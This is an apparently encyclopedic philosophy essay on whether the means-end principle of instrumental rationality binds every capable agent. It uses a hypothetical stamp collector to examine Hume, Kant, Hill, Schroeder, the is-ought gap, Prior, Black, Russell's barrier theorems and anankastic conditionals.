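# Imminent normativity: whether instrumental rationality binds any sufficiently capable agent

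## What it would mean for practical reason to bind any agent

Practical reason is the capacity to settle, through reflection, what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether this capacity comes with its own norms, so that anything able to pursue ends ought to follow certain rules, whatever its origin and whatever it wants. Much of the disagreement concerns instrumental rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Its central rule, the means-end principle, requires an agent either to intend the means it believes necessary to an end it intends or to give up the end.

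"Imminent normativity" is the claim that the norms binding an agent arise from its own practical reasoning and need no outside source. The label is not established, and the usual word for "arising from within" is "immanent". But critical theorists such as Jaeggi, in *How to Derive Ought from Is*, and Stahl, in *What is Immanent Critique?*, use that word for norms they find in social practices.

### The stamp collector

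Imagine an agent of unknown origin, which may have been built or may have evolved. It wants only to complete a stamp collection, and it fully intends to do so. It believes that only one dealer has the last stamp it needs, that the dealer will sell the stamp to someone else tomorrow, and that it will therefore complete the collection only if it intends to write to the dealer today. Yet it neither writes nor intends to, although nothing prevents it from writing and its goal has not changed. In what sense, if any, has something gone wrong?

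A slightly different belief would clear the agent of fault. If it thought that a second dealer also had the stamp, it could sensibly skip the letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes two subtler cases in which an agent is not at fault. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that this will unavoidably cause pain, need not intend the pain, since she may expect to pull the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. She does need to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Neither excuse applies to the stamp collector, because it believes that it must intend to write the letter and must form that intention now.

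An end can be an action, here completing the collection, or a state of affairs, here the collection's being complete, though the difference matters little in this case. Philosophers usually use "means" for the agent's actions and intentions, so writing the letter is a means, while the pen and paper are merely things the agent uses. A means can help cause the end, as writing to the dealer would, or be part of achieving it, as putting the last stamp in the album would be part of completing the collection.

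### Coherence and reasons

One complaint against the collector is that its attitudes do not fit together. It intends to do something and believes it will fail unless it forms a second intention, which it has not formed. This complaint relies on a coherence requirement, which requires an agent's attitudes to fit together whether or not each one is right. An observer can therefore apply it to the collector without any view on whether stamps are worth collecting.

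Another complaint is that the collector had a reason to write. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. One reason can outweigh another, so the fact that an agent has a reason to write does not mean that it ought to. To find out what reasons the collector has, an observer may have to consider the dealer's actual stock or the worth of the finished collection, as well as whether the collector's attitudes fit together.

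One complaint can apply without the other, as three cases in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry show. A man's strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to smoke, and he believes that he must light up to do it. Intending to light up would fit his intention to smoke, but if his reasons depend on what would best satisfy his strongest desires as a whole, it is not what he ought to intend. A woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing its contents with tonic fits everything she wants and believes, but if her reasons depend on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start it. His intention to press the button coheres with all his other attitudes.

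The collector could be in the position of the woman with the petrol. If the dealer sold the stamp last week, writing a letter would make the collector coherent again but gain it nothing. The madman's case raises a deeper problem, since he has made no mistake of fact. Whether he ought to press the button depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, an agent ought to do what would best satisfy its strongest desires, so he ought to press it. A value-based theory ties reasons to what is worth pursuing independently of anyone's desires, so presumably he ought not to. The stamp collection is harmless, but it raises the same problem. If a complete set of stamps has no value, a value-based theorist can find the collector incoherent and still deny that it had any reason to write.

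Agents might still have reason to be coherent, much as they have reason to care for their children. But that claim needs an argument, and pointing out that the collector is incoherent does not provide one.

### Rules that apply and rules that have authority

Anyone can make up a standard. *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) describes a boy named Jacob who writes down rules for anyone who enters his treehouse, one of which is to speak in rhyme. If Naftali visits and speaks in prose, there is a sense in which he ought to have rhymed. But most people feel a difference between what Naftali should do by the treehouse rules and what he really should do. Jacob's rule is a formal norm, a standard that people can meet or break whether or not they have reason to care about it. *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (McPherson 2016) gives an even simpler example,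 a rule that players must touch their noses while making any chess move. It is clear who breaks this rule, but a player can ignore it without being confused about anything.

The words used to state a norm don't show whether it is merely formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives the example that there is a reason to castle early in chess. This is a correct use of "reason", but the rules and strategy of chess don't bind someone who would rather be out walking. To mark the difference, we can say that a norm has authority if agents have genuine reason to meet it, a reason that bears on what they ought to do and not only on how they score by some standard.

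McPherson tries to clarify the idea of authority with an example. Someone concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, and that prudence requires her to take the money and run. Torn, she asks what she ought to do. She thinks she already knows what she morally and prudentially ought to do, so she must be asking about another "ought", one that could settle the conflict between morality and prudence. McPherson takes this role in deliberation as the best guide to what authority is.

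Philosophers call a norm categorical if nobody can escape it by changing what they want. McPherson, drawing on Philippa Foot, argues that being categorical is neither sufficient nor necessary for authority. Etiquette is categorical, since rudeness remains rude even when the offender doesn't care about manners, but that doesn't give it authority. Followers of Hume hold that all authority rests on desires, and although they may be wrong, they aren't misusing the word "authority". So a rule doesn't gain authority just by applying to every agent. If Jacob announced that his rhyming rule covers every agent in the universe, the stamp collector would break it with each unrhymed remark but would still have no reason to care.

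Some philosophers doubt that there is any clear idea here. Foot wrote that the relevant use of "ought" "makes no sense at all", and Derek Baker finds mostly metaphor and table-thumping in attempts to explain it. On the view that McPherson calls deflationary pluralism, morality has moral authority, prudence has prudential authority, and no further authority ranks above them. This view implies that the torn woman is not asking a real question, which is hard to believe for anyone who has been in her position. That objection has some force, but it supports only the conclusion that people have a concept of such authority, and leaves open whether anything fits the concept. McPherson and Plunkett take seriously, without endorsing, the possibility that several notions of authority are equally good and that the norms they pick out can conflict. In that case, "ought the collector to be coherent?" might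 have more than one correct answer.

### Four claims about the collector

The thesis that practical reason binds any agent can mean at least four things, here in rising order of strength.

- The behavioural claim: sufficiently capable agents will in fact tend to take the means to their ends. Most capable agents with the collector's end and beliefs would write to the dealer.
- The standard claim: an agent that fails to take the means makes a mistake by a standard that applies to it as an agent. The collector has made such a mistake, whatever the merits of stamps.
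- The authority claim: an agent has genuine reason to meet that standard, so that it ought to meet it. The collector ought to put itself right, whether only by writing or, on a wide-scope reading of the requirement, by writing or giving up the collection.
- The content claim: meeting the standard commits every agent to particular ends, such as prudence or respect for others. The collector cannot consistently pursue its stamps without also caring about, say, its own future or the projects of other agents.

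The claims are ordered from least to most ambitious, but a later claim need not entail the earlier ones, since a standard can apply to agents that nearly always break it. More importantly for the arguments to come, support for a weaker claim does not carry over to a stronger one.

Even if the behavioural claim is true, and capable agents write to dealers as reliably as stones fall, nothing so far makes a collector's failure to write a mistake. The collector would be an exception to a generalisation, and perhaps less capable than it looked. On the usual view, as Jaeggi describes it, we can predict how a granite stone will fall from its weight and the Earth's pull, but nothing follows about how it ought to fall. She disputes part of that view, arguing that granite that crumbles is a poor specimen of granite and that someone building a kitchen counter can rightly call it a bad stone. Yet she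 too thinks it peculiar to tell the stone that it ought not to crumble, as if it faced a practical question. Getting from a regularity in behaviour to a standard for it takes another premise. Many philosophers expect that premise to be normative because of the is-ought gap, the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises solely about what is.

Most writers on the subject accept the standard claim, that someone in the collector's position violates some requirement, but they disagree about whether anyone ought to comply with it. Joseph Raz treats such incoherence as a sign that an agent's rational capacities are working badly. Good eyesight, similarly, is valuable because it generally helps people find their way about, but it does not follow that seeing well benefits a person on every occasion. An agent set on killing his boss would gain nothing worth having by becoming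 more efficient at it. So the collector could be malfunctioning, by a standard that applies to it because it is an agent, without having any reason to do better today. An error theorist, who holds that there are no genuine facts about what anyone ought to do, can also accept the standard claim and reject the authority claim. A standard can exist even if no one ought to follow it, and few people find error theory attractive as a view of the rules of chess.

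A standard without authority can still make a practical difference. In *The Authority of Formality*, Woods (2018) argues that people collectively treat etiquette, law and the rules of games as important for assessing one another, and as licensing particular sanctions against those who break them, although these standards do not provide reasons of their own in the way that morality is often thought to. Agents that depend on one another might treat means-end coherence the same way and shun an unreliable collector. This would explain why incoherence brings social penalties, but it would not give a solitary collector a reason to write.

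The authority claim could be true even if practical reason places few limits on an agent's ends, as the madman's case shows. If every agent ought to do what serves its strongest desires, then he ought to press the button, and his obligation is as genuine as anyone's. Even if he may satisfy the requirement by abandoning the war, the requirement does not favour that over pressing the button. The collector could likewise write its letter and fully meet the standard while caring only about stamps, with no thought for its own old age or the rival collector it has outbid. Only the content claim would supply an argument against the ends themselves, so it bears most closely on the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Using the content claim against that thesis would also require showing that intelligent agents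 do as they ought.

### What turns on the authority claim

The authority claim matters in metaethics because it offers a possible case of an "ought" that does not depend on what anyone wants. Which letter the collector ought to write depends on its ends. But if the authority claim holds without any prior values, the demand to take the means or give up the end binds every agent that has ends, including one with no desire to be coherent. A sceptic could then no longer reject moral requirements on the ground that no "ought" binds agents regardless of what they want.

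The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* sets out two standing disputes that depend on this. One is between internalists and externalists about reasons. Internalists, following Bernard Williams, hold that an agent has reason to do something only if doing it would advance some motivation the agent already has. Externalists deny this. Internalists can point to the collector's love of stamps as its reason to write the letter, but this explanation relies on a rational connection between the motivation and the letter. The means-end principle is the most obvious candidate for that connection. If the principle binds only agents who want to follow it, it is not clear how the collector's love of stamps can give it reason to write a letter that it has no inclination to write.

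The other dispute is between realists, who hold that facts about reasons exist independently of anyone's deliberation, and constructivists, who hold that norms get their force from their relation to the agent's own will. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hold that the basic principles of practical reason bind us because we commit ourselves to them whenever we will anything. This is the purest form of imminent normativity, and it should be easiest to defend for the means-end principle. A constructivist who could not show that the collector is bound to take the means to its own end would be unlikely to show that it is bound to respect other people.

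If the authority claim fails, advice to take the means can still have value, but it needs support from elsewhere. Philosophers often say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so that a reason to pursue an end gives rise to a reason to take the means to it. This is contentious. If the only way to improve a college's policy is to kill the old don who blocks every change, some would deny that the value of the improvement gives anyone any reason to kill him. A principle of transmission also yields no reasons by itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality points out, because without a reason for some end there is nothing to transmit. Someone who tells the collector that it ought to write would then be assuming that the collection is worth completing, or that the collector has reason to satisfy its desires.

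## Hume and Kant on whether reason commands the means (1739–1785)

Modern arguments about the means-end principle go back to two eighteenth-century texts. David Hume argued that reason cannot move anyone to act. If he is right, it is hard to see how reason could require the stamp collector to write its letter. Immanuel Kant thought that the requirement to take the means followed from what it is to will an end.

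### Hume's two arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume attacked the old idea that people are virtuous so far as they make their passions obey reason. "Passion" here covers desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never motivate any action of the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will.

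Hume begins by distinguishing demonstration, which traces relations among ideas, as in mathematics, from probable reasoning, which traces causes and effects. Demonstration alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic affects his actions only by informing a judgement about causes. Causal reasoning cannot move us without passion either. The prospect of pleasure or pain from a thing makes us want it or want to avoid it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe is causally connected with that thing. Reasoning finds the connections, and our actions vary with it, but the impulse comes from the original feeling. If we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us.

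Hume argues that reason cannot oppose a passion because it cannot produce action on its own. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason could supply that impulse, it could also produce an action by itself. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When people describe a struggle between reason and passion, he suggests, they have mistaken a calm passion, such as benevolence or the love of life, for reason, because neither produces much noticeable feeling.

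In a separate argument, Hume contrasts passions with beliefs. A belief represents the world and is false if the world is otherwise, whereas a passion is an "original existence" that copies nothing. When he is angry, he writes, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty or more than five foot high. For Hume, being contrary to reason means disagreeing with the facts, which something that represents nothing cannot do. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to one's greater.

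Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. In one, the passion rests on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist. In the other, someone acting on a passion chooses means insufficient for the end because they misjudge causes and effects. The stamp collector fits neither case. It hasn't formed the intention to write, but it has no false belief about the dealer and hasn't misjudged what a letter would achieve.

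### Does Hume think that reason requires the means?

Philosophers often use "Humean" for the view that reason cannot assess an agent's ends but does require the agent to take the means to them. Hume's text gives this instrumentalist reading some support. He lists choosing insufficient means among the things people call unreasonable. He also writes that when he wills an action as a means, his willing is "secondary", so he must become indifferent to the action as soon as he learns it will not work. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, in a passage quoted in Radcliffe's *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument* (1997), he observes that we are "guided by reason and design" when we adapt means to ends.

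Elijah Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume recognised no practical requirements at all. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard defended similar readings, though Korsgaard had earlier taken Hume for an instrumentalist. Millgram's case rests mainly on the logic of Hume's arguments. If all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, and neither kind ends in a practical conclusion, then no reasoning does, including reasoning about means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, works out that he can get one from the top of the refrigerator, has no competing desire, and still forms no intention to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, he has made no mistake. Most people are built so that wanting the fruit would make them want to fetch it, but someone built differently would not be irrational.

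Instrumentalists reply that Hume denies practical force only to reason *alone*, and that means-end reasoning starts from a desire. Millgram answers that instrumentalists themselves treat desires as premises. Nearly all reasoning needs premises, so "reason alone" would then not distinguish practical reasoning from any other kind. An instrumentalist also has to explain why Hume insists that "even then 'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". If reason required the means, an agent with true beliefs and no intention to act on them would be at fault, and Hume mentions no such fault.

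Defenders of the sceptical reading have their own difficulties. Nicholas Sturgeon found the sceptical position so implausible that he could hardly believe Hume took it seriously. Millgram traces it to Hume's theory of mind, in which ideas resemble pictures and only their vividness determines their role. A belief is a more vivid picture than an imagining. More evidence makes a belief more vivid but never turns it into a desire, and no other degree of vividness is left for desires. Desires therefore cannot be pictures, and reasoning, which works only on what pictures represent, cannot produce them. This explains why Hume found his premises obvious. It also makes them less useful to anyone else, since, as Millgram concedes, a believer in practical reasoning would call it a third kind of reasoning. Hume's later *Enquiry* contains an argument that looks instrumentalist, and Millgram suggests that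 Hume had by then given up his view of vividness.

The "ought" in Hume's "ought only to be the slave" is an odd word for a sceptic to use, and odder because he complains later in the same work about writers who slide from "is" to "ought". Perhaps he means only that philosophers should not expect reason to do any other job, but he doesn't explain.

Hampton read Hume's remark about preferring a lesser good as an explicit denial of the means-end requirement, taking the "greater good" to be the means to whatever end the agent prefers. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, objects that this makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means. Finlay knows of no passage where Hume explicitly denies the requirement, but thinks the denial follows from Hume's claim that passions, volitions and actions are never true or false and so never contrary to reason. That seems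 the safer basis for the sceptical reading, because it doesn't depend on an unusual sense of "good".

Radcliffe defends a more modest version of the instrumentalist reading than the usual one. She defines instrumentalism as the view that reason's only practical function is to inform agents of the means to their ends, and she argues that it need not include a command to take those means. Hume can hold this view, and it fits his text well. But the means-end principle needs such a command. Without it, an agent that learns the means to its ends and ignores them has broken no rule.

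### Kant's three kinds of imperative

Kant started from a different idea of the will than Hume. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own representation of a law. Deriving actions from laws takes reason, so he identified the will with practical reason. Hume's problem of how reason could influence the will therefore does not arise for Kant in the same form.

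Kant holds that human wills respond to inclination as well as reason, so people don't always do what they recognise through reason as good. Principles of reason therefore apply to them as imperatives, which Kant expresses with the word "ought". A perfectly good or "holy" will is subject to the same principles, but "ought" doesn't apply to it because it follows them by its own nature.

A hypothetical imperative applies only if one has a certain end, while a categorical imperative applies whatever one's ends. Imperatives of skill are hypothetical, and they specify the means to any end a person might have, whether or not the end is good. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth as instructions.

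Imperatives of prudence are also hypothetical, but they concern happiness, an end that Kant thinks every human being has by natural necessity. He calls them counsels because nobody can know for certain what would make them happy. Wealth might bring worry and envy, and a long life might be a long misery. Experience supports only general advice, such as advice on diet or frugality, that promotes welfare on average.

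Kant holds that the imperative of morality is categorical, and he uses the example of a lying promise to show how it differs from advice about one's own advantage. Such advice would warn against the promise because the liar will lose credit if people find out. A categorical imperative would forbid the promise as evil in itself, and would bind even someone who was certain never to be caught.

### Whoever wills the end wills the means

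Kant then asks how each imperative is possible, meaning how it can bind the will. He thinks imperatives of skill hardly need discussion, because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Kant calls this proposition analytic, meaning that the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried.

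Kant argues that to will something as my effect is to think of myself as the cause that will bring it about, and therefore as using means. So if I know that only one action will produce the effect, and I completely will the effect, I also will the action. Identifying that action takes further knowledge. For example, I have to learn from geometry, rather than from analyzing willing, that a secure way to bisect a line is to draw two arcs from its endpoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces philosophers' continuing focus on *necessary* means to this discussion.

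Imperatives of prudence would be analytic in the same way if anyone could specify the means to happiness. The moral imperative is not analytic, because it connects an action with the will without presupposing that the agent wills anything else. Kant therefore thinks that only the possibility of the moral imperative needs explaining.

The argument may prove too much. If willing the end includes willing the means, as being a bachelor includes being unmarried, then nobody can will the end without willing the means. The stamp collector would be impossible, or would never really have willed to complete its collection. There would also be nothing for reason to command. Kant reserves "ought" for a will that may fall short, and Finlay makes this a test for any supposed command of reason, which must be at least logically possible to violate. *Hypothetische Imperative als reflexive Urteile* attributes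 the problem to critics wrongly taking "analytic" to mean that one statement semantically implies another.

The usual reply relies on Kant's qualification about reason having decisive influence. On this view, the analytic claim describes a fully rational will, which always takes the means to its ends. An imperfect will can fail to take them, so the same principle is a command for it. The collector can therefore exist and be at fault.

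But a description of rational agents does not by itself give anyone a reason to be like them. It is just as analytic that a perfect follower of Jacob's treehouse rules speaks in rhyme, and Naftali still has no reason to. Mark Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, discusses a version of the reply that Korsgaard finds in Kant, though she regards it as a relic of his early rationalism and prefers another account. On this version, the "ought" expresses a demand to emulate more perfectly rational beings. Schroeder points out that this requires the further premise that any agent ought to do what a rational agent would do. That premise is close to the authority claim, so an argument that uses it cannot establish that claim.

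Schroeder proposes that the concept of willing an end contains "*ought* to will the means". This allows for people who fail to will the means, but it seems to license too much, because it implies that someone who wills to be an axe-murderer ought to sharpen his axe. Schroeder answers on Kant's behalf that nobody can will such an end in the relevant sense. People can choose bad ends, but the categorical imperative prevents the part of the will that sets laws for itself from producing them. This is hard to accept, since Kant counts a poisoner's instructions among the imperatives of skill and sets aside whether the end is good. If Schroeder is right, the duty to take the means holds only for ends that morality permits, so it can hardly serve as an example of a norm simpler than morality.

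### Hill's single principle

Thomas Hill offered a different solution in *The Hypothetical Imperative* (1973). He held that particular imperatives, such as counting calories if one wants to lose weight, rest on a single general principle that requires every rational agent to "take the necessary means or else give up the end". The axe-murderer can satisfy it by giving up murder. In Finlay's milder example, a man intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finds that he can get one only by stealing it. Hill's principle does not require him to steal, because he can give up the plan.

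The blogger KBJ (2009) quotes Hill's summary of the demands of practical reason, "Do what you will", and warns readers not to confuse it with "Do what you want". The difference matters to Hill's case because people can want things idly, but willing an end involves commitment. The principle is a very plain statement of imminent normativity, since it requires a person only to "follow through on what he himself wills".

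Hill's principle is open to doubt as a reading of Kant. It has wide scope, meaning that it governs a combination of attitudes, so an agent can satisfy it by giving up the end. A narrow-scope requirement requires an agent who has the end to take the means. Schroeder argues that Kant's hypothetical imperatives have narrow scope, since Kant writes that their necessity rests on a presupposition, whereas Hill's principle binds all agents whatever they will. That would make Hill's principle categorical in Kant's own sense, and Kant would have been wrong to think that only the moral imperative posed a difficulty. Hampton accepted this consequence, holding that hypothetical imperatives share the "mysterious objectivity" of the categorical one and are no easier to explain.

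In a later paper, *Hypothetical Imperatives*, Schroeder (2012) compares the two readings to traffic law. In his example, New York State prohibits drivers from turning right on a red light. A driver who doesn't turn right complies with the law, while someone who leaves the state merely escapes it. An agent that gives up its end complies with the principle on Hill's reading but only escapes it on the narrow reading. Kant writes that "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim", which sounds more like escape than compliance.

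Hill's principle might be correct even if Kant didn't hold it, but it would still face a worry that Schroeder raises. Kant thought that autonomous agents answer only to laws they give themselves. A principle that binds every rational agent, whatever it has willed, seems to get its authority from somewhere else. Hill can say that the collector chose its end, and so chose what it must follow through on, but the collector still didn't choose the requirement to follow through.

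### Which of the four claims each supports

Hume's account supports the behavioural claim on either reading. Desire for an end spreads to the means, and desire for a particular means fades once the agent learns that it will not work. Millgram, drawing on a theory of evolution that Hume lacked, adds that organisms sensitive to their own causal reasoning are likely to do better than others. This is only a tendency, and Hume observes that people often knowingly act against their interest. The standard claim needs the stronger instrumentalist reading, on which reason requires the means, and the text does not support that reading. Hume's arguments do not support the authority claim either, because they give the collector no standard of reason to break. He rejects the content claim outright, since he thinks reason does not commit an agent even to its own greater good.

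Kant treats the fully rational will as an ideal that human beings often fail to meet, so he makes no prediction about how capable agents will behave. He holds both the standard claim and the authority claim, but his argument from analyticity supports only the first. It shows that the collector in one sense falls short of a fully rational will, but not that the collector has reason to be more like one. Hill's principle extends the standard to every rational agent, but it also doesn't show that they have reason to meet it.

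Kant also holds the content claim, since he thinks reason commits every rational being to the moral law. But he does not derive this commitment from the means-end principle. The poisoner can follow every imperative of skill, and people have happiness as an end by nature, however well they take means. The case for the moral law needs what Kant calls a synthetic argument, which he postpones to the last part of the *Groundwork*.

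## Deriving "ought" from facts about ends and means (1960–1979)

Kant tried to connect ends with means by analysing what it is to will something. In the 1960s philosophers asked whether a simpler argument would do. If someone wants a result and only one action will bring it about, does it follow from these facts alone that he ought to perform that action? If so, anyone who knew the facts about the stamp collector could deduce that it ought to write its letter. The standard objection to such deductions comes from one paragraph by Hume.

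### Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought"

The paragraph closes *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of the *Treatise*'s third book. Hume writes that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume thinks the change matters because "ought" expresses a new relation. He asks for an explanation of how anyone could deduce this relation from others entirely different from it, which he says "seems altogether inconceivable".

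Hume says that the deduction seems inconceivable and that authors owe their readers an account of it, but he does not say that it is impossible. Later philosophers turned the complaint into a general thesis, the is-ought gap, which they often call Hume's Law. First Things' *Ought and Is* traces another name, "Hume's Guillotine", to Max Black. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that scholars disagree about how to interpret the paragraph. He reads it as closely connected to the preceding arguments about whether reason alone can tell virtue from vice. The paragraph mentions neither ends nor means. Hume still connects morality to facts. He says that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you won't find the vice until you look into your own breast and find a feeling of disapproval, which is itself a matter of fact.

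Two earlier passages in the section bear more directly on whether practical reason binds any agent. In one, Hume considers the view that right and wrong are eternal laws, "obligatory on every rational mind". He argues that proving this takes more than pointing out the relations on which the laws supposedly rest. One must also prove that those relations are connected to the will in every well-disposed mind, however much such minds otherwise differ. Hume thinks nobody can prove this in advance of experience, because only experience teaches us what causes what. But his demand is about what would move an agent, so someone who thinks a law can bind an agent without moving it, as Kant thought of imperfect wills, does not need to meet it.

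In the other passage, a man sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it is delicious, and chooses the wrong means of reaching it. Hume had already allowed people to call these two kinds of mistake unreasonable, but he now denies that a third kind could enter into our reasoning about actions. The stamp collector's failure would have to be a third kind, so this is about as close as Hume comes to denying the means-end principle outright. But he is trying to show that mistakes of fact are innocent, and he may not have had a case like the collector's in mind.

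### Prior's disjunction and Russell's barriers

The logician Arthur Prior showed in "The Autonomy of Ethics" (1960) that a valid argument can have an "ought" in its conclusion even if its premises contain none. This refutes an obvious defense of the gap between "is" and "ought", which is that a valid argument only draws out what its premises already contain and so can't introduce an "ought".

In standard logic, a sentence entails its disjunction with any other sentence. The factual sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England" therefore entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." If this disjunction is normative, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a factual premise. If it isn't, he can combine it with another factual premise, "Tea-drinking is not common in England," to derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly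 normative. Either way, some valid argument has factual premises and a normative conclusion.

Nobody could use either argument to decide what to do. Someone who accepts the disjunction because the English drink a lot of tea has learned nothing about how to treat New Zealanders. Someone who knows that the English don't drink much tea would need another reason to accept it, most likely the belief that New Zealanders ought to be shot. This suggests that there is a gap between "is" and "ought", but that the simple statement of it is wrong.

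Gillian Russell, first in work with Greg Restall and then in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), restates the gap so that it survives Prior's argument. The method is easiest to see in a case without an "ought". No list of white swans entails that all swans are white, because adding a black swan to any situation in which the list is accurate leaves the list accurate but makes the generalisation false. Prior's trick works here as well, since "this swan is white" entails "this swan is white or all swans are white". Yet nobody concludes from this that we can prove something about all swans from a fact about one.

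For "ought", Russell keeps the facts fixed and varies the norms, that is, which possible situations count as ideal. A sentence is descriptive if changing the norms can never turn it from true to false. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms would make it false. It follows that no consistent set of descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. If one did, there would be a situation in which the premises and the conclusion were all true. Some change in the norms would then make the conclusion false but leave the premises true, which contradicts the entailment.

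Prior's disjunction is neither descriptive nor normative by these definitions. If tea-drinking is common, no change in the norms can make the disjunction false, so it isn't normative. But it isn't descriptive either, because a change in the norms can make it false when tea-drinking is rare and it is true only because New Zealanders ought to be shot. So Prior doesn't reach a normative conclusion when he derives the disjunction from the fact about tea, and his premises aren't purely descriptive when he uses it as one of them. This seems right, but the simple theorem also fails to cover other mixed sentences, such as "If Jones promised, he ought to pay", which are common in moral argument. Much of the later work on barriers concerns how to handle them.

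The theorem also deals only with logical form. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" isn't valid by its form alone, and people accept it because of what "bachelor" means. If the meaning of "ought" were tied to wanting in a similar way, facts about wants could still yield conclusions about what people ought to do.

### Fischer's queen

Max Black's "The Gap Between 'Is' and 'Should'" (1964) contains an argument that looks much less like a trick than Prior's:

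Fischer wants to mate Botwinnik. The one and only way to mate Botwinnik is for Fischer to move the queen. Therefore, Fischer should move the queen.

The premises report a chess player's desire and a position on the board. The conclusion looks like real guidance, and it would be strange to accept the premises while doubting it. Max Black concluded that the inference is valid and that the gap between "is" and "ought" does not exist, at least in its usual form.

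If the argument is valid because of its form, it must remain valid with other ends and means. The blog *Philosophy, et cetera* (2010) gives an apparent counterexample: "If you want to torture children, you should volunteer as a babysitter." This could be true in a sense, but if we learn that someone does want to torture children, we don't conclude that he should volunteer. He shouldn't want to torture them in the first place. Some inferences from desires are still valid. From "If you want to torture children, you should seek psychiatric help" and the fact that he wants to torture them, it follows that he should seek help.

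The chess argument seems better because we assume that winning at chess is fine. Suppose a gunman will shoot a hostage if Fischer wins. Fischer still wants to mate Botwinnik, and moving the queen is still the only way to do it, but few people would say he should move it. Replacing "wants" with "intends" doesn't help, since Fischer might intend to win before he hears of the gunman.

Black could retreat to a weaker conclusion, that Fischer has *some* reason to move the queen, which the hostage's life outweighs. By the same reasoning, the torturer would have some reason to volunteer as a babysitter. Some philosophers accept this and others find it absurd, depending on whether they think reasons come from desires or from what is worth pursuing. The premises don't settle that dispute, so even the weaker conclusion doesn't follow from them alone.

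Adding a premise such as "Everyone should do whatever is the only way to get what they want" would make Black's argument valid, but the premise contains a "should", so he would no longer have derived an "ought" from an "is". The case of the torturer also makes the premise look false. Black might say that it is true by definition. But then he doesn't need to state it, just as nobody needs to add that bachelors are unmarried before inferring from "Fritz is a bachelor" that Fritz has no wife, and the counterexample to the original argument still applies. If the premise is instead a substantive claim about what agents really ought to do, it is a strong version of the authority claim, and Black would be assuming it without supporting it.

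A better explanation is that "should" here only describes what an end requires. To mate Botwinnik, Fischer has to move the queen. The conclusion then follows, and it remains true after the gunman appears. But it rests mostly on the second premise, because what mating requires depends on the board, not on what Fischer wants. His desire only identifies which end the speaker has in mind. The torturer "should" volunteer in this same limited sense, so we can also say without contradiction that he shouldn't.

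Russell's test shows why it is easy to get confused here. The test holds Fischer's desires and the position of the pieces fixed, and varies which outcomes are ideal. If the conclusion means that Fischer really ought to move the queen, it becomes false when the ideal outcome is a draw, so it is normative and the barrier prevents Black's premises from entailing it. If the conclusion reports what mating requires, changing the ideal doesn't affect its truth, so it is descriptive and the barrier doesn't apply. Black therefore can't have both a valid inference and a conclusion with authority while using "should" in the same sense.

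Even the thin reading doesn't give us the means-end principle, which concerns what an agent believes and intends. If Fischer hadn't noticed the winning move, mating would still require it, but he wouldn't be incoherent for playing something else. Likewise, we can work out from the dealer's stock and closing date that completing the collection requires a letter, but this gives us no standard by which the collector, as an agent, has made a mistake. So Black's argument doesn't establish the standard claim either.

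### What "If you want to go to Harlem" means

The thin reading needs evidence from language, or it will look ad hoc. Linguists call the relevant sentences "anankastic conditionals", from the Greek for "necessity". *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou 2006) collects the standard examples. Georg Henrik von Wright's was "If the house is to be made habitable, it ought to be heated", which means that heating is necessary for the house to be habitable. Kjell Johan Sæbø's was "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." R. M. Hare contrasted "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" with "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor." Asking the waiter is a way to satisfy the desire, whereas the advice to see a doctor treats the desire as a symptom.

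Such sentences are hard to analyse. In *Whither Anankastics?* (2014), Dunaway and Silk explain Angelika Kratzer's standard theory, on which "ought" involves a set of possible worlds and a ranking of them. The set contains the worlds that fit the relevant facts, such as where the waiter is standing. The ranking reflects some ideal, such as the satisfaction of your desires. "You ought to ask the waiter" is true if you ask him in all the highest-ranked worlds. An "if" clause narrows the set to worlds in which the clause is true, but does not change the ranking.

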